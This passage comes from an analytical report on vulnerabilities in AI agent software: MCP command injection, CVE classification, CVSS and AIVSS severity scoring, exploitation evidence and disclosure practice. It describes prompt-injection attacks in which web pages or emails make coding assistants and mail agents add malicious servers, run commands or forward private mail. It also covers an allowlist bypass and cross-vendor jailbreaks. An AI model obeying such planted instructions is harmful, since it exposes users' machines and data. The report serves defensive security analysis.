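OX rates all six as critical, but the middle column shows that they don't support equally strong boundary claims. GPT Researcher is an easy case because opening a web page doesn't give the page's owner permission to run programs on the visitor's computer. Requiring an account hardly limits attacks on Bisheng, since anyone can create one. With LiteLLM, a reader would also want to know whether accounts without administrator rights can add servers.

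LangFlow's maintainers could object that OX itself describes the product as designed for local use. That objection could be tested on a fresh installation. If the installation accepts network connections and issues tokens to strangers, the supplier's default is at fault. If an operator first has to expose it through a documented setting, LangFlow has the stronger case under the CVE rules on defaults.

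### What OX ran and what it estimated

OX executed commands on six live platforms. One was Letta, a service for building agents with memory, whose web interface offered only network connections to MCP servers. OX intercepted a request from the interface's "Test connection" function, changed the connection type to stdio and added a command. The command ran on Letta's production servers, which is direct evidence that the attack worked there.

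OX also submitted a malicious test server to 11 registries where developers look for MCP servers, and nine accepted it. That is evidence of weak checks by the registries, but it has little to do with command injection, because a malicious server can harm anyone who installs it, however carefully the application handles its settings. Rule 4.1.7 of the CVE Program forbids CNAs to treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability.

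The evidence for the larger numbers is less direct. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* refers to more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers. flyingpenguin gives the exact number as 7,374 and attributes it to Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. A Shodan listing shows that a server is reachable, but not that a stranger can get to the page where users add MCP servers or that OX ran anything on the server.

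OX's summary gives an upper estimate of "up to" 200,000 vulnerable instances but does not show a calculation. Tom's Hardware kept that qualification in its article but dropped it from the headline, which included the phrase "200,000 AI servers at risk".

The figure of 150 million downloads is the weakest evidence of exposure. flyingpenguin lists 73 million for the MCP Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, another library for building MCP software. These add up to 152 million, so they are probably the basis of OX's total. Automated systems download the same package again each time they build a program, and someone who installs FastMCP may also download the SDK it depends on. Many of the applications built with these packages may never let a user choose a command.

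### Whose mistake is it?

Anthropic argues that the transport exists to start local servers so that applications can use them. Almost any program could be an MCP server, so the transport has to run whatever command the developer gives it. Python's `subprocess` module does the same, and if a website passes a visitor's text to it, people blame the website.

OX proposed that developers list the permitted commands in advance and let users choose only from that list. Alternatively, it suggested a setting such as `allow_unsafe_command_execution=True`, which developers would have to turn on before the SDK would run an arbitrary command. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic also declined proposals to block high-risk programs by default and to require signed security manifests in marketplaces.

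The SDK receives commands as text, so it can't determine whether the developer or a visitor wrote them. OX's own example of the `allow_unsafe_command_execution` setting applies it to a safe call, which starts `python` with `myapp.py`. If every harmless local server needs a setting labelled unsafe, developers may learn to turn it on without thinking.

OX's best evidence for a design problem is that separate teams kept making the same mistake. Besides its own 17 entries, OX lists five related vulnerabilities that other researchers reported in 2025 and 2026. The mistake is also easy to overlook. Users add a network server by entering a web address, and a developer who puts both kinds of server on one form may not notice that the entry for a stdio server amounts to a command line. Letta and DocsGPT, a document assistant, didn't show users the stdio option, but their servers still accepted it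 from anyone who edited the request.

The MCP project itself has made a point close to OX's complaint, though about one particular feature. Its proposal *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server*, which covers applications that install a local server with one click, warns that without explicit requirements, developers "may unknowingly create vulnerable installation flows".

The number of repeated mistakes doesn't show how common they are. flyingpenguin counts more than 32,000 code repositories that depend on the Python SDK, and OX did not test a random sample of them. To find out how often developers make this mistake, somebody would have to examine such a sample and count only the applications that let users add servers.

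Flyingpenguin considers Flowise the most important case because its developers did try to filter the input, by allowing only certain commands and stripping special characters. OX got around this with `npx`, a permitted program that runs JavaScript packages but can also run any command through its `-c` option. The test created an empty file, and the flaw was assigned CVE-2026-40933.

According to flyingpenguin, the bypass of Flowise's list discredits the argument that developers should protect themselves. But the same bypass would have worked if Anthropic had put that list into the SDK, because the list checked the program's name and not what its arguments could do. OX's proposal to let users choose among complete, pre-configured commands would avoid the problem, and application developers can adopt it without waiting for Anthropic.

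A safer interface would probably prevent some of these mistakes, and Anthropic could provide one without conceding that the current SDK has a vulnerability.

### One identifier or many?

The MCP project's security policy, as published in July 2026, states that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox" and that the SDK doesn't protect a stdio client and server from each other. A malicious server can already run code because the client started it, and a malicious client already controls the server. The policy therefore excludes reports in which one can only crash or hang the other. It doesn't settle disputes over whether such behaviour is a vulnerability.

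The attacker OX describes is a visitor who gets an honest client to start the wrong program, rather than the client or the server itself. The policy accepts injection flaws only when they arise from the specification or an official SDK, so the project would have to decide whether this one arises there or in the application that passed on the visitor's text.

Rule 4.2.14 of the CVE Program determines how many identifiers to assign when products are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality or specification. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) must assign a separate identifier to each known vulnerable implementation if there is a secure way to use that functionality or specification, and a single identifier for all of them if there isn't. A CNA that isn't sure should assign separate identifiers.

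OX's own example of intended use is strong evidence that secure use is possible. If the developer hard-codes the command as `python myapp.py`, a visitor cannot change it. OX also advises operators to let user input select only trusted, pre-configured commands. Rule 4.2.14 therefore calls for separate identifiers. The vulnerable products that received identifiers did receive separate ones. Even a CNA that could not decide whether secure use was possible should have assigned them separately.

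OX could instead cite rule 4.2.13, which requires products that are vulnerable because they share vulnerable code to share one identifier. Several of the affected products do pass their input to the same SDK object. But LiteLLM and Bisheng have patched their flaws without a change in the SDK's behaviour. If each supplier can fix its product alone, the flaws are more plausibly in the products than in the SDK.

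Anthropic's classification is therefore the better reading of the CVE rules. A researcher could overturn it by showing that an outsider can change what runs in an application that gives the SDK only a fixed command. A specification that required clients to accept commands from remote users would also count against it, because clients would have no secure way to comply. The MCP project gets its CVE identifiers through GitHub, so a researcher with such evidence would apply there first.

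The same reasoning applies to LangChain's MCP adapter, which passes the developer's settings to the SDK. According to flyingpenguin, LangChain told OX that the application's author must validate untrusted input. OX's intended-use example for the adapter again has a fixed command, so the adapter can also be used securely.

### Approval without seeing the command

OX also reported the problem in coding assistants, including Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini-CLI, GitHub Copilot and Windsurf. These assistants list their MCP servers in a settings file that they can edit. Hidden instructions in a web page can lead the assistant to add a server the attacker chose, whose command then runs on the user's machine.

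Only Windsurf received an identifier from this part of OX's research. The other assistants ask the user for at least one approval before changing the file, so their vendors did not accept the reports as vulnerabilities. flyingpenguin quotes Cursor's reply that the behaviour is by design because the user must accept the edit. It presents Google's reply about Gemini-CLI as a version of the same answer, but Google's wording was "Known issue, no CVE, no fix planned near-term". That wording acknowledges an issue but does not show that Google intended the behaviour.

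OX describes the Windsurf attack as "zero-click", although the user takes part in it. The victim visits a website and copies a prompt that looks legitimate. The website then serves different content to Windsurf, which edits the settings file without showing the user the change or requiring a click to approve it, and runs the new command. OX also lists Cursor under zero-click attacks in its summary, but further down the page it describes Windsurf as the only editor that required no interaction.

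OX objects that users of the other assistants can approve an edit without knowing what it contains. The MCP project's proposal suggests a way to test this objection. It would require the client to display the exact, full command, including all arguments, before a one-click installation. The proposal doesn't cover edits made by the assistant, but the user needs the same information in both cases.

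A tester could have the assistant add a server whose command creates an empty file, and record the approval dialogue. How much the user's approval covers depends on the dialogue's wording, as it does with a prompt to trust a folder. The vendor would have a good case for calling the result intended if the dialogue displayed the whole command, but not if it asked only whether to update a settings file.

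Some vendors rejected OX's reports on different grounds, saying that the command runs inside a sandbox and can't reach other users' data. OX accepts this but replies that an attacker could still mine cryptocurrency, route traffic through the vendor's machines or get free computing power. A customer who is allowed to run any program in the sandbox can already do some of this, so the evidence would have to show that the customer exceeded a limit on what the vendor had agreed to provide. The output of a harmless command wouldn't be enough, but a bill that another customer had to pay would be convincing.

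### Is a public preview publicly available?

A vendor can also acknowledge a flaw without assigning it a CVE identifier. Check Point presented eleven findings in six agent frameworks at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. Google reportedly refused at first to accept a finding. Microsoft reportedly paid a bounty but did not assign a CVE identifier because the product was not generally available.

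A vendor's first refusal is weak evidence that the reported behaviour is not a flaw, because the vendor may have read the report hurriedly or the report may have been unclear. If the vendor later changes its mind, it helps to know whether the researcher supplied a better demonstration or the vendor reconsidered who should be able to do what. Only a change prompted by a better demonstration would mean that the original report lacked evidence.

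Microsoft's reported reason resembles CVE Program rule 4.2.10, which says CNAs should not assign identifiers for products that "are not and were never publicly available". But a product can be publicly available before it reaches general availability, the stage at which the vendor considers it finished and offers normal support. Many vendors release a public preview months earlier, which anyone who signs up can use.

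The CVE rules capitalise terms defined in the programme's glossary, and "publicly available" is in lower case, so it presumably has its ordinary meaning. A preview that anyone could download or sign up for was publicly available in that sense, whatever the vendor called it. Withdrawing the preview later wouldn't change this, because the rule excludes only products that were never available. A private preview for a few invited customers would be a harder case.

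A vendor has a better argument if the preview runs entirely on its own servers, because customers may not need to do anything once the vendor fixes the flaw. But hosting alone doesn't exclude a product from the CVE Program, which has an `exclusively-hosted-service` tag for records of products that exist only as hosted services.

To settle a case like this, the researcher should record how she got access to the product. A saved copy of the sign-up page or a package in a public registry would show that outsiders could obtain it. She should also record whether customers had to install an update, change a password or check for earlier intrusions, because the lack of an identifier makes those tasks harder even if the product was only a preview.

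A researcher may not need to open a dispute. Since August 2026, rule 4.2.1.3 has distinguished between a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) that denies a vulnerability and one that accepts it but chooses not to assign an identifier. If the CNA accepts the vulnerability and the flaw is still private, the researcher can request an identifier from a CNA of last resort. A bounty payment alone may not prove that the vendor accepted the flaw as a vulnerability, because some programmes also pay for other useful reports. A message from the vendor calling it a vulnerability would be better evidence.

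### What a "disputed" record means

Anyone may dispute a decision about whether a vulnerability exists, whether to assign an identifier or what a CVE record contains. Under Section 4.6 of the rules, such disagreements are normal. The CNA should first try to resolve the matter with the people involved. If that fails, the dispute must follow the programme's separate policy. When a decision involves unusual judgement, the CNA should also consult others, such as fellow CNAs or people who know the flaw.

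A dispute can end with the record corrected, left unchanged or rejected. A CNA may reject a record if it concludes that no vulnerability exists, but it must explain why. It can also keep the record and tag it `disputed`, but it must include an explanation in the record. CVE Program members that display the record must show both the tag and the explanation. This rule doesn't apply to everyone who copies CVE data, so another company's scanner or dashboard might show the identifier and severity without mentioning the dispute.

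The "disputed" tag shows that somebody contests the record, but not who is right, and the accompanying explanation may describe very different disagreements. One vendor may claim that the attack doesn't work on any released version, which another researcher can test. Another may accept that the attack works but call the behaviour intended, so the reader has to compare the attack with what the vendor promised. In the second case, an operator whose installation matches the one in the demonstration is at risk even if the vendor's classification is correct.

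CVE-2025-46059 concerns LangChain's Gmail toolkit, which lets an agent work with a user's mailbox. According to the original record, a crafted email could lead to arbitrary code execution through indirect prompt injection. The record also included the supplier's objection that the code execution was introduced by user-written code that didn't follow LangChain's security practices. A CNA can change a record at any time, so anyone who cites the dispute should check whether the record is still tagged as disputed and give the date they checked.

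A researcher could test LangChain's explanation in the supplier's note by installing the affected version, giving the agent only the Gmail toolkit as its documentation describes, and sending the email to a test account. If the attacker's command runs, the explanation is wrong. If the command runs only after the researcher adds her own function that executes the model's output, LangChain is right about where the code execution comes from.

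In that second case, rule 4.2.14 would direct the CNA to the application that contains the added function, since the toolkit can be used without it. If the researcher wrote that application only for her demonstration and never released it, rule 4.2.10 would weigh against giving it an identifier.

She might also find that the email makes the agent, using only the toolkit's tools, forward private messages to a stranger. That could be a serious flaw in an application that reads mail from outsiders, but it would not confirm the record's claim that an email can execute code.

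## Severity scores and evidence of real attacks

People who read a vulnerability report usually want to know whether the flaw exists, how much harm it could do and whether attackers have used it. A severity score rates only the potential harm, so a CVE record tagged "disputed" can still have a score above 9 out of 10.

In May 2026, the maintainers of PraisonAI, a framework for running several agents together, distinguished between whether a flaw existed and how severe it was. One of the framework's servers let anyone start the operator's agents without logging in. The maintainers said that "the authentication bypass is unconditional in the shipped legacy server", but that its impact depended on what the operator had set the agents up to do (The Hacker News, 2026).

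### How CVSS 4.0 produces a number

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains CVSS, the severity scale from 0 to 10. According to Red Hat (2023), it released version 4.0 on 1 November 2023. A scorer chooses a value for each of 11 base metrics, which Sophos lists in two groups. Five describe how hard the attack is:

| Metric | Values | For the hypothetical mail agent |
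|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network, adjacent, local, physical | Network, because the attack arrives by email |
| Attack complexity | Low, high | Low, if the attacker has no defence to get around |
| Attack requirements | None, present | None, if the attack works on any ordinary installation |
| Privileges required | None, low, high | None, because anyone can send an email |
| User interaction | None, passive, active | Depends on what the user has to do |

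The other six rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, low or none, first for the vulnerable system and then for any other systems the attacker can reach through it.

The formula places each combination of metric values in one of 270 groups, whose scores came from experts' comparisons, and then adjusts the score slightly for the combination's position within its group. Changing one metric can therefore move the score a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether the combination moves to another group.

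Suppose a planted email can make the mail agent use its tools. With broad permissions, the agent can run any command on the user's computer, so all three impacts on that computer are high. With narrow permissions, it can only read and relabel one folder of invoices and reply to the sender, so the loss of confidentiality and integrity is low and availability doesn't suffer. If the attacker reaches no other system, the base scores are:

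| What the user has to do | Broad permissions | Narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the agent reads new mail by itself | 9.3 (Critical) | 6.9 (Medium) |
| Ask for a summary of the day's mail (passive) | 8.7 (High) | 5.3 (Medium) |
| Approve the agent's action (active) | 8.6 (High) | 5.1 (Medium) |

Narrowing the permissions lowers the score by 2.4 to 3.5 points. Adding an approval prompt to an agent that already waits for the user's request lowers it by only 0.1 or 0.2, because passive and active interaction fall in the same CVSS group here. This is true even if the prompt shows the user the exact command.

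Classifying the request for a summary as passive interaction is a judgement. Finite State, a security vendor, describes interaction as active when a user intentionally interacts with the payload, for example by enabling macros in a document, and as passive when the user could not spot and avoid the activity. Asking for a summary fits the passive description better, because the user doesn't know the hostile email is there.

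CVSS also has no field for an attack success rate. One scorer could count the model's unpredictability as an attack requirement, as the CVSS specification does for race conditions, which may take an attacker several tries to win. That would lower the middle score for broad permissions from 8.7 to 7.7. Another scorer could set attack requirements to "none" because the attacker needs no special installation. A published score should therefore include its vector, the string of abbreviations that records every choice. `UI:N` means the attack needs no user interaction, and `AT:P` means the scorer counted an attack requirement as present.

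Operators can adjust the base score for their own installation. According to Rapid7 (2023), a score labeled CVSS-B uses the base metrics alone, CVSS-BT adds information about threats, CVSS-BE adds the operator's environment, and CVSS-BTE includes all three. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) also covers supplemental metrics, such as whether an attacker could automate the attack and whether it endangers people. These add context without changing the score.

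### Why a high score does not show that a flaw is real

CVSS scoring does not include testing the product, so a scorer takes the report's description of the flaw as given. The fabricated curl report that named a nonexistent function could therefore have had a correct score for the flaw it described.

CVSS version 3.1 had an optional metric, Report Confidence, for recording how sure people were that the flaw existed. Version 4.0 dropped it, according to an article on Vulners, a vulnerability database. Scorers who doubt a whole report now have no metric for recording that doubt.

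The base score also uses the worst-case value of the threat metric, Exploit Maturity. The metric's values are Attacked, Proof-of-Concept and Unreported, and a scorer who leaves it blank gets the same number as one who selects Attacked. For the mail agent with broad permissions and no user interaction, that number is 9.3. It falls to 8.9 if researchers have published only a proof of concept, and to 8.1 if nobody knows of an exploit. A value of Attacked does not show that an attack succeeded, because the specification also allows it when attempts have been reported or ready-made exploit tools exist.

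Scorers often disagree, too. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to rate common vulnerabilities under version 3.1. The users were inconsistent about attack vector, user interaction and scope. Version 4.0 replaced scope with separate metrics for the impact on other systems. When 59 of the users rated the same vulnerabilities again nine months later, 68% of them changed a severity rating. About 30% of the users had never read the CVSS documentation.

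That study predates CVSS 4.0 and did not test flaws in agents. Its result for user interaction is still a reason for caution, because the mail agent's rating depends on whether an ordinary request counts as interaction. Most participants (80%) considered CVSS useful despite its problems, which is reasonable if they use it for a rough first sort.

### OWASP's score for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from the CVSS 4.0 score and raises it for features that could let an agent do more damage. Huang (2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and the security vendor Spektion (2026) still gave it as the current version in mid-2026.

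The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors: autonomy, tools, reliance on natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents and self-modification. If C is the CVSS score and F the sum of the factors, the formula is:

AIVSS = (C + (10 − C) × F/10 × T) × M

T reflects the evidence of exploitation. It is 1 for a flaw under attack, 0.97 for one with a proof of concept and 0.5 for a theoretical one. M is 1 if the operator's defences are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong.

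Suppose the mail agent with broad permissions and no approval scores 1 each for autonomy and tools, and the other eight factors add up to 3. With a proof of concept and no mitigation, its severity score rises from 9.3 to 9.6. With narrow permissions and required approval, autonomy scores 0 and tools 0.5, and the severity score rises from 5.1 to 6.8. The safer design gets the larger increase because its starting score is further below 10, so the gap between the two agents shrinks from 4.2 points to 2.8.

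The formula also depends heavily on its defaults. If an assessor doesn't set T, the formula uses 0.97, as if a working exploit existed. OWASP defends this by arguing that attackers can quickly turn a description of an agent flaw into an attack. In its example of an attacker gradually changing an assistant's goals, the default helps raise a CVSS score of 2.1 to an AIVSS score of 7.1. If the flaw were only theoretical, the AIVSS score would be 4.7.

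That example scores user interaction incorrectly. OWASP rates it as active because the attacker has to hold a dialogue with the assistant, but in CVSS the metric covers only users other than the attacker. With user interaction set to none, the CVSS score rises from 2.1 to 6.3 and the AIVSS score from 7.1 to 8.6. OWASP presents the difference between 2.1 and 7.1 as showing that the agent's capabilities are the main source of risk, but much of that difference comes from a base score that was too low.

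Nobody appears to have published a test of whether different assessors give the same agent the same AIVSS score. If a second assessor gave the narrow, approval-only mail agent half a point more on two factors, its score would rise from 6.8 to 7.2 and its rating from Medium to High. OWASP says the lowest value of M is provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report their experience. For now, the ten factors are probably more useful as a list of things to restrict than as a way to calculate a score.

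### What shows that attackers have used a flaw

Evidence of exploitation has to come from attackers' behaviour. The usual kinds support different conclusions:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A victim's logs | An attacker's input, the action that followed and the damage | How many other victims there are |
| Decoy servers | Attackers are sending exploits, and what they do if one works | Whether they have harmed anyone |
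| A recovered attack tool | Somebody has prepared to exploit the flaw | Whether the tool worked or who was a target |
| An official list of exploited flaws | An agency has accepted evidence of exploitation | Often, who was attacked and with what result |

Press reports often use "exploited" for probes, attempts and successful compromises. In a probe, someone looks for vulnerable systems or checks whether a system has the flaw. In an attempt, an attacker sends input that should produce the harmful effect. In a successful compromise, the attacker achieves that effect on a system without its owner's permission. Successful attacks on honeypots are harder to classify because their owners put these decoy servers online to attract attacks.

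In one well-documented case, attempts to attack Langflow, the agent-building tool, succeeded against decoy servers. *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), by the cloud security company Sysdig, describes a flaw in a web address that Langflow deliberately leaves open so that visitors without accounts can run public workflows. The server accepted a workflow definition from the visitor and ran any Python code in it. GitHub published the advisory at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026, and within hours Sysdig had put vulnerable Langflow servers online as decoys.

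The first attack arrived at 16:04 the next day, just under 20 hours after the advisory. Four internet addresses sent identical code that would run `id`, a command that prints the current user's identity, and send the output to an outside server. These were attempts to run code, but only to find out which servers were vulnerable.

Later attackers used their own scripts. One listed directories, tried to read the system's user file, ran `id`, and then tried to download a second program. The `id` command returned the name of the Langflow account, which showed that the code had run. At 20:55, nearly 25 hours after the advisory, an attacker began copying environment variables, where operators often store passwords and keys. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) correctly gives separate times for the first attempt and the first successful theft of data.

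Sysdig's title overstates its evidence by claiming that attackers "compromised Langflow AI pipelines in 20 hours". Sysdig recorded the events on its own decoys and names no victim. The decoys do show that attackers had working exploits within about a day, even though Sysdig found no public proof of concept on GitHub at the time of the first attack. Sysdig set up the decoys after the advisory, so they can't rule out earlier attacks.

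Sysdig recorded six source addresses in 48 hours, but there were probably fewer attackers. Sysdig thinks one operator probably controlled the first four addresses. The other two sent stolen data to the same server, so they may also have belonged to one person.

Sysdig saw less evidence of an attack in the PraisonAI case. The old server's code had authentication switched off, which exposed one address that listed the configured agents and another that ran them. *CVE-2026-44338* (Clark, 2026) reports that a scanner calling itself "CVE-Detector/1.0" requested the list 3 hours and 44 minutes after GitHub published the advisory on 11 May, but never sent the request that would have run the agents.

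This was an unusually informative probe. Requesting the list without a password uses the flaw, and Clark writes that the reply confirmed the bypass. The scanner obtained some configuration details but didn't run a workflow, use a tool or spend the operator's money. Clark infers that the scanner was compiling a list of vulnerable servers for later use, which is plausible, but the requests alone can't establish it.

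The press described the event more strongly. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Targeted PraisonAI Vulnerability Hours After Disclosure* refers to "exploitation attempts", and The Hacker News also describes attempts to exploit the flaw. Both relied on Sysdig, so all three accounts describe the same observation of one scanner.

### The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue is a public list of flaws that attackers have used. To add a flaw, CISA requires a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of active exploitation and a clear remedy, such as an update. CISA counts attempted exploitation as well as successful exploitation, including attempts that fail because the target is a decoy. It does not count scanning, security research or the publication of a proof of concept.

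By those criteria, Sysdig's Langflow records look sufficient. The PraisonAI scan probably isn't, although the scanner did get access without logging in. When Sysdig published its account on 19 March, CISA had not yet listed the flaw as exploited, but it had listed an earlier Langflow flaw, CVE-2025-3248, in May 2025.

A KEV entry is strong evidence that a flaw is real and that attackers are interested in it. The absence of an entry is much weaker evidence of safety, because CISA may not have received or reviewed the evidence yet. Flaws without a CVE identifier, including many in hosted agents, can't qualify.

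Most published flaws will probably never appear in the catalogue. At the CVE Program's July forum, Robert Hansen of Rude Evidence said the number of disclosed vulnerabilities was growing much faster than the number that attackers use. An operator therefore has good reason to patch a Medium flaw that is under attack before a Critical one that nobody has exploited, if both are present and attackers can reach them.

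### The EU's three definitions

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, gives the difference between a flaw and an attack legal consequences. As published in November 2024, Article 3 has three definitions, each narrower than the one before:

| Term | Definition in brief | Evidence for the mail agent |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit | Code showing that the model's output reaches `eval` unchecked, and a test showing that email can influence it |
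| Exploitable vulnerability | One that an adversary could use effectively under practical operating conditions | The attack works on the released version with ordinary settings |
| Actively exploited vulnerability | One for which "reliable evidence" shows that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission | A user's logs show a stranger's email, the expression it led to and the program that then started |

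The second definition affects what manufacturers may sell. From 11 December 2027, they must not put products on the EU market with known exploitable vulnerabilities. The third triggers a duty to report, which has applied since 11 September 2026 and covers products already on the market. After becoming aware of active exploitation, a manufacturer has to send:

- an early warning within 24 hours
- a fuller notification within 72 hours, with the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and any measures that users can take
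- a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single platform. A severe incident affecting the product's security has the same first two deadlines, but its final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

The Act doesn't specify what makes evidence reliable. Its preamble describes active exploitation as a case where the manufacturer establishes that a malicious actor used a flaw to cause a security breach affecting the manufacturer's users or other people. It also exempts flaws found through good-faith testing, so a researcher's exploit doesn't trigger the 24-hour deadline, however convincing it is.

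Attacks on decoys are harder to classify. An attacker who breaks into a Langflow honeypot is malicious and has no explicit permission, but the owner wanted the attack and no user has lost anything. The event would count under CISA's criteria. Under the EU definition, a manufacturer could argue that it doesn't yet have evidence of a breach, while a regulator could reply that the attacker exploited the flaw in somebody's system. The manufacturer should at least start looking for victims, because attackers who find decoys by scanning the internet are likely to find real servers too.

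The Cyber Resilience Act has no separate reporting rule for software that includes a language model. Its main article on AI covers systems that the EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk, and lets compliance with its own security requirements count towards compliance with those in the AI Act. The word "susceptibility" in the first definition seems broad enough to cover a model that follows planted instructions. The reporting duty would then depend on whether a malicious actor had used that susceptibility in a real system.

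Some agents fall outside the Act. It covers a supplier's remote processing if the product needs that processing to perform one of its functions, but it generally doesn't cover a service that exists only online. It also doesn't impose a manufacturer's duties on people who publish open-source software without any commercial activity.

### When nobody has seen an attack

"No known exploitation" may mean that people looked carefully and found nothing, or that they had no way to detect an attack. Suppose there is a 10% chance that attackers have used a flaw in a particular installation. If the operator's logs would reveal 95% of such attacks and she finds nothing, the chance drops to about 0.6%. If the logs would reveal only 20%, it drops to about 8%, so finding nothing is weak evidence that no attack occurred.

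Agents often resemble the second case because an attack can look like ordinary use. If a stranger's email makes the mail agent forward a bank statement, the mail server records a message that the user's own account sent through a permitted tool. The operator can recognise the attack only if she also kept the incoming email, the model's tool request with its arguments, and any approval the user gave, and then connects these records.

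PraisonAI's logs had this problem even without prompt injection. Clark notes that successful requests without a password looked identical to legitimate ones in the application's logs, so operators had to check network traffic for requests that lacked an authorisation header. He also recommends checking the model provider's bills from 11 May onwards, since an attacker who ran the agents repeatedly would have run up charges for the operator.

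CVSS gives little weight to missing logs. In OWASP's example, a bug leaves several agents with missing or incorrect records. It gets a CVSS score of 5.3 because the agents still work and the bug itself leaks nothing. AIVSS raises the score to 8.3, which is easier to defend when an operator later has to find out whether an attacker used some other flaw.

A supplier can make "no known exploitation" more informative by stating what it searched, as in "We found no hostile tool calls in 90 days of complete logs from 40 customers." If the product never recorded its tool calls, the supplier should say that it cannot tell whether anyone has exploited the flaw.

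## How findings about agents are reported and disclosed

A supplier can search its logs for attacks on a flaw only after it learns of the flaw. Whoever finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell first and how long to wait before telling everyone else. In software security, the finder usually reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishes it on an agreed or announced date, a practice called coordinated disclosure. This works for agents when the flaw is in ordinary code, but nearly every step is harder when the flaw is in how a model behaves.

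### The conventional sequence

For the `eval` flaw in the hypothetical mail agent, coordinated disclosure would go like this:

1. The researcher privately sends the developers the affected version, the hostile email and the result.
2. They acknowledge the report and tell her when to expect an answer.
3. They install the same version and reproduce the attack.
4. They replace `eval` with code that accepts only simple comparisons, and she tests the repair.
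5. They write an advisory that lists the affected and fixed versions, and obtain a CVE identifier.
6. They publish the advisory with the new release. She publishes her own account then or a little later.

Two international standards cover how suppliers handle reported flaws. ISO/IEC 29147 covers dealings with outsiders, such as receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers internal work, such as verifying the flaw and developing a remedy. The process is messier in practice than in the standards, and *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) spends part of its 121 pages on what to do when it goes wrong.

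Researchers set disclosure deadlines because a supplier could otherwise keep a flaw secret indefinitely. The best-known deadline is 90 days, used by Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Under the policy it adopted in 2021, if the supplier fixes the flaw within 90 days, the team waits 30 days after the fix before publishing technical details, so that users have time to upgrade.

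A strict 90-day disclosure deadline for Porat's LangGraph flaws would have expired 16 days before LangChain released the deserialisation change. Publishing at that deadline would have put few up-to-date users at risk, because the earlier SQL fix had already broken the attack chain.

### Who should receive the report

Now suppose that a planted email makes the mail agent forward a bank statement, and that no line of code is faulty. At least four parties could do something about it:

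| Party | What it can change | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Train the model to resist such instructions, or filter its input | Other wordings may still work |
| Framework maintainers | Enforce permissions and approvals in code | Developers may not turn them on |
| Author of the mail tool | Refuse to send to unknown addresses | The agent may have another way to send data |
| Company running the agent | Separate reading mail from sending it | Other companies' agents are unchanged |

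When an attack makes an agent leak private mail, the company running the agent, the model provider and the maker of the mail tool can each truthfully reply that somebody else could have prevented it. The researcher should usually start with the company running the agent, because it chose to combine private mail with a sending tool and can separate them today. If the attack works beyond that one product, she should also tell the other two and ask each for a change it can make, since a model provider will probably close a complaint about a mail tool's permissions.

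The model provider needs details that reporting forms often don't request. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Developers told them they need to know the model's version, how the reporter reached it (for example, through a website or inside another company's product) and the location, which can affect what laws apply. Most of the systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

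### When the service changes during the case

A researcher can't reinstall last month's version of a hosted agent to repeat a test, as she could with an old version of a Python package. If an email that exploited the agent stops working on the twentieth day, the vendor may have fixed the problem, or an unrelated model update may have changed the result.

A researcher who finds an attack on an AI agent should save her evidence before she sends the report, and ask the vendor to reproduce the attack on the version that was live when she tested it. If the attack later fails, she should ask whether the vendor made a deliberate change. If the vendor doesn't answer, she can write that the attack stopped working in her tests between two dates, but not that the vendor fixed it.

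Deciding when a flaw is fixed enough to publish is also difficult. If the flaw is an unsafe call to `eval`, researchers can publish once a release removes it. But if a new filter cuts a prompt injection attack's success rate from 40% to 4%, the attack still works, and a researcher who waited for a complete fix might never publish.

A researcher and the vendor could agree at the start on a publication date and a way of measuring progress. On that date, the advisory would describe the flaw as mitigated and give the attack's success rates before and after the mitigation. The researcher could explain the technique but leave out the attack's exact wording while it still works. If the vendor has also limited what the agent can do, for example by blocking unknown recipients, the advisory should state this separately, because that protection doesn't depend on the model's response.

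### One attack on many vendors' models

An attack on one model may also work on competing models, as Dziemian and colleagues found when they reran winning attacks from Gray Swan's competition. A researcher who tells only one vendor leaves the others exposed, and attackers could use that vendor's advisory to try the attack on other models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, describes universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

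Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same vulnerability. Researchers therefore can't rely on one developer to warn the others, and often have to complete a separate form for each developer.

Telling more vendors about an attack creates more chances of a leak. If vendors learn of it on different days and each gets 90 days before publication, the earliest deadline would expose the others before their time is up. Setting one publication date for all of them avoids this, though a vendor told late gets less time. The researcher can limit the damage from a leak by sending every vendor a description of the technique, but sending the text of the working attack only to those with a secure way to receive it.

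No disclosure date suits everybody when the affected model has open weights, meaning anyone can download and run it. Its developer can release a more resistant version but can't replace the copies people already have, including modified ones. Operators of those copies have to limit the agent's tools themselves, so they need a public warning more than users of a hosted service do.

### One report for several recipients

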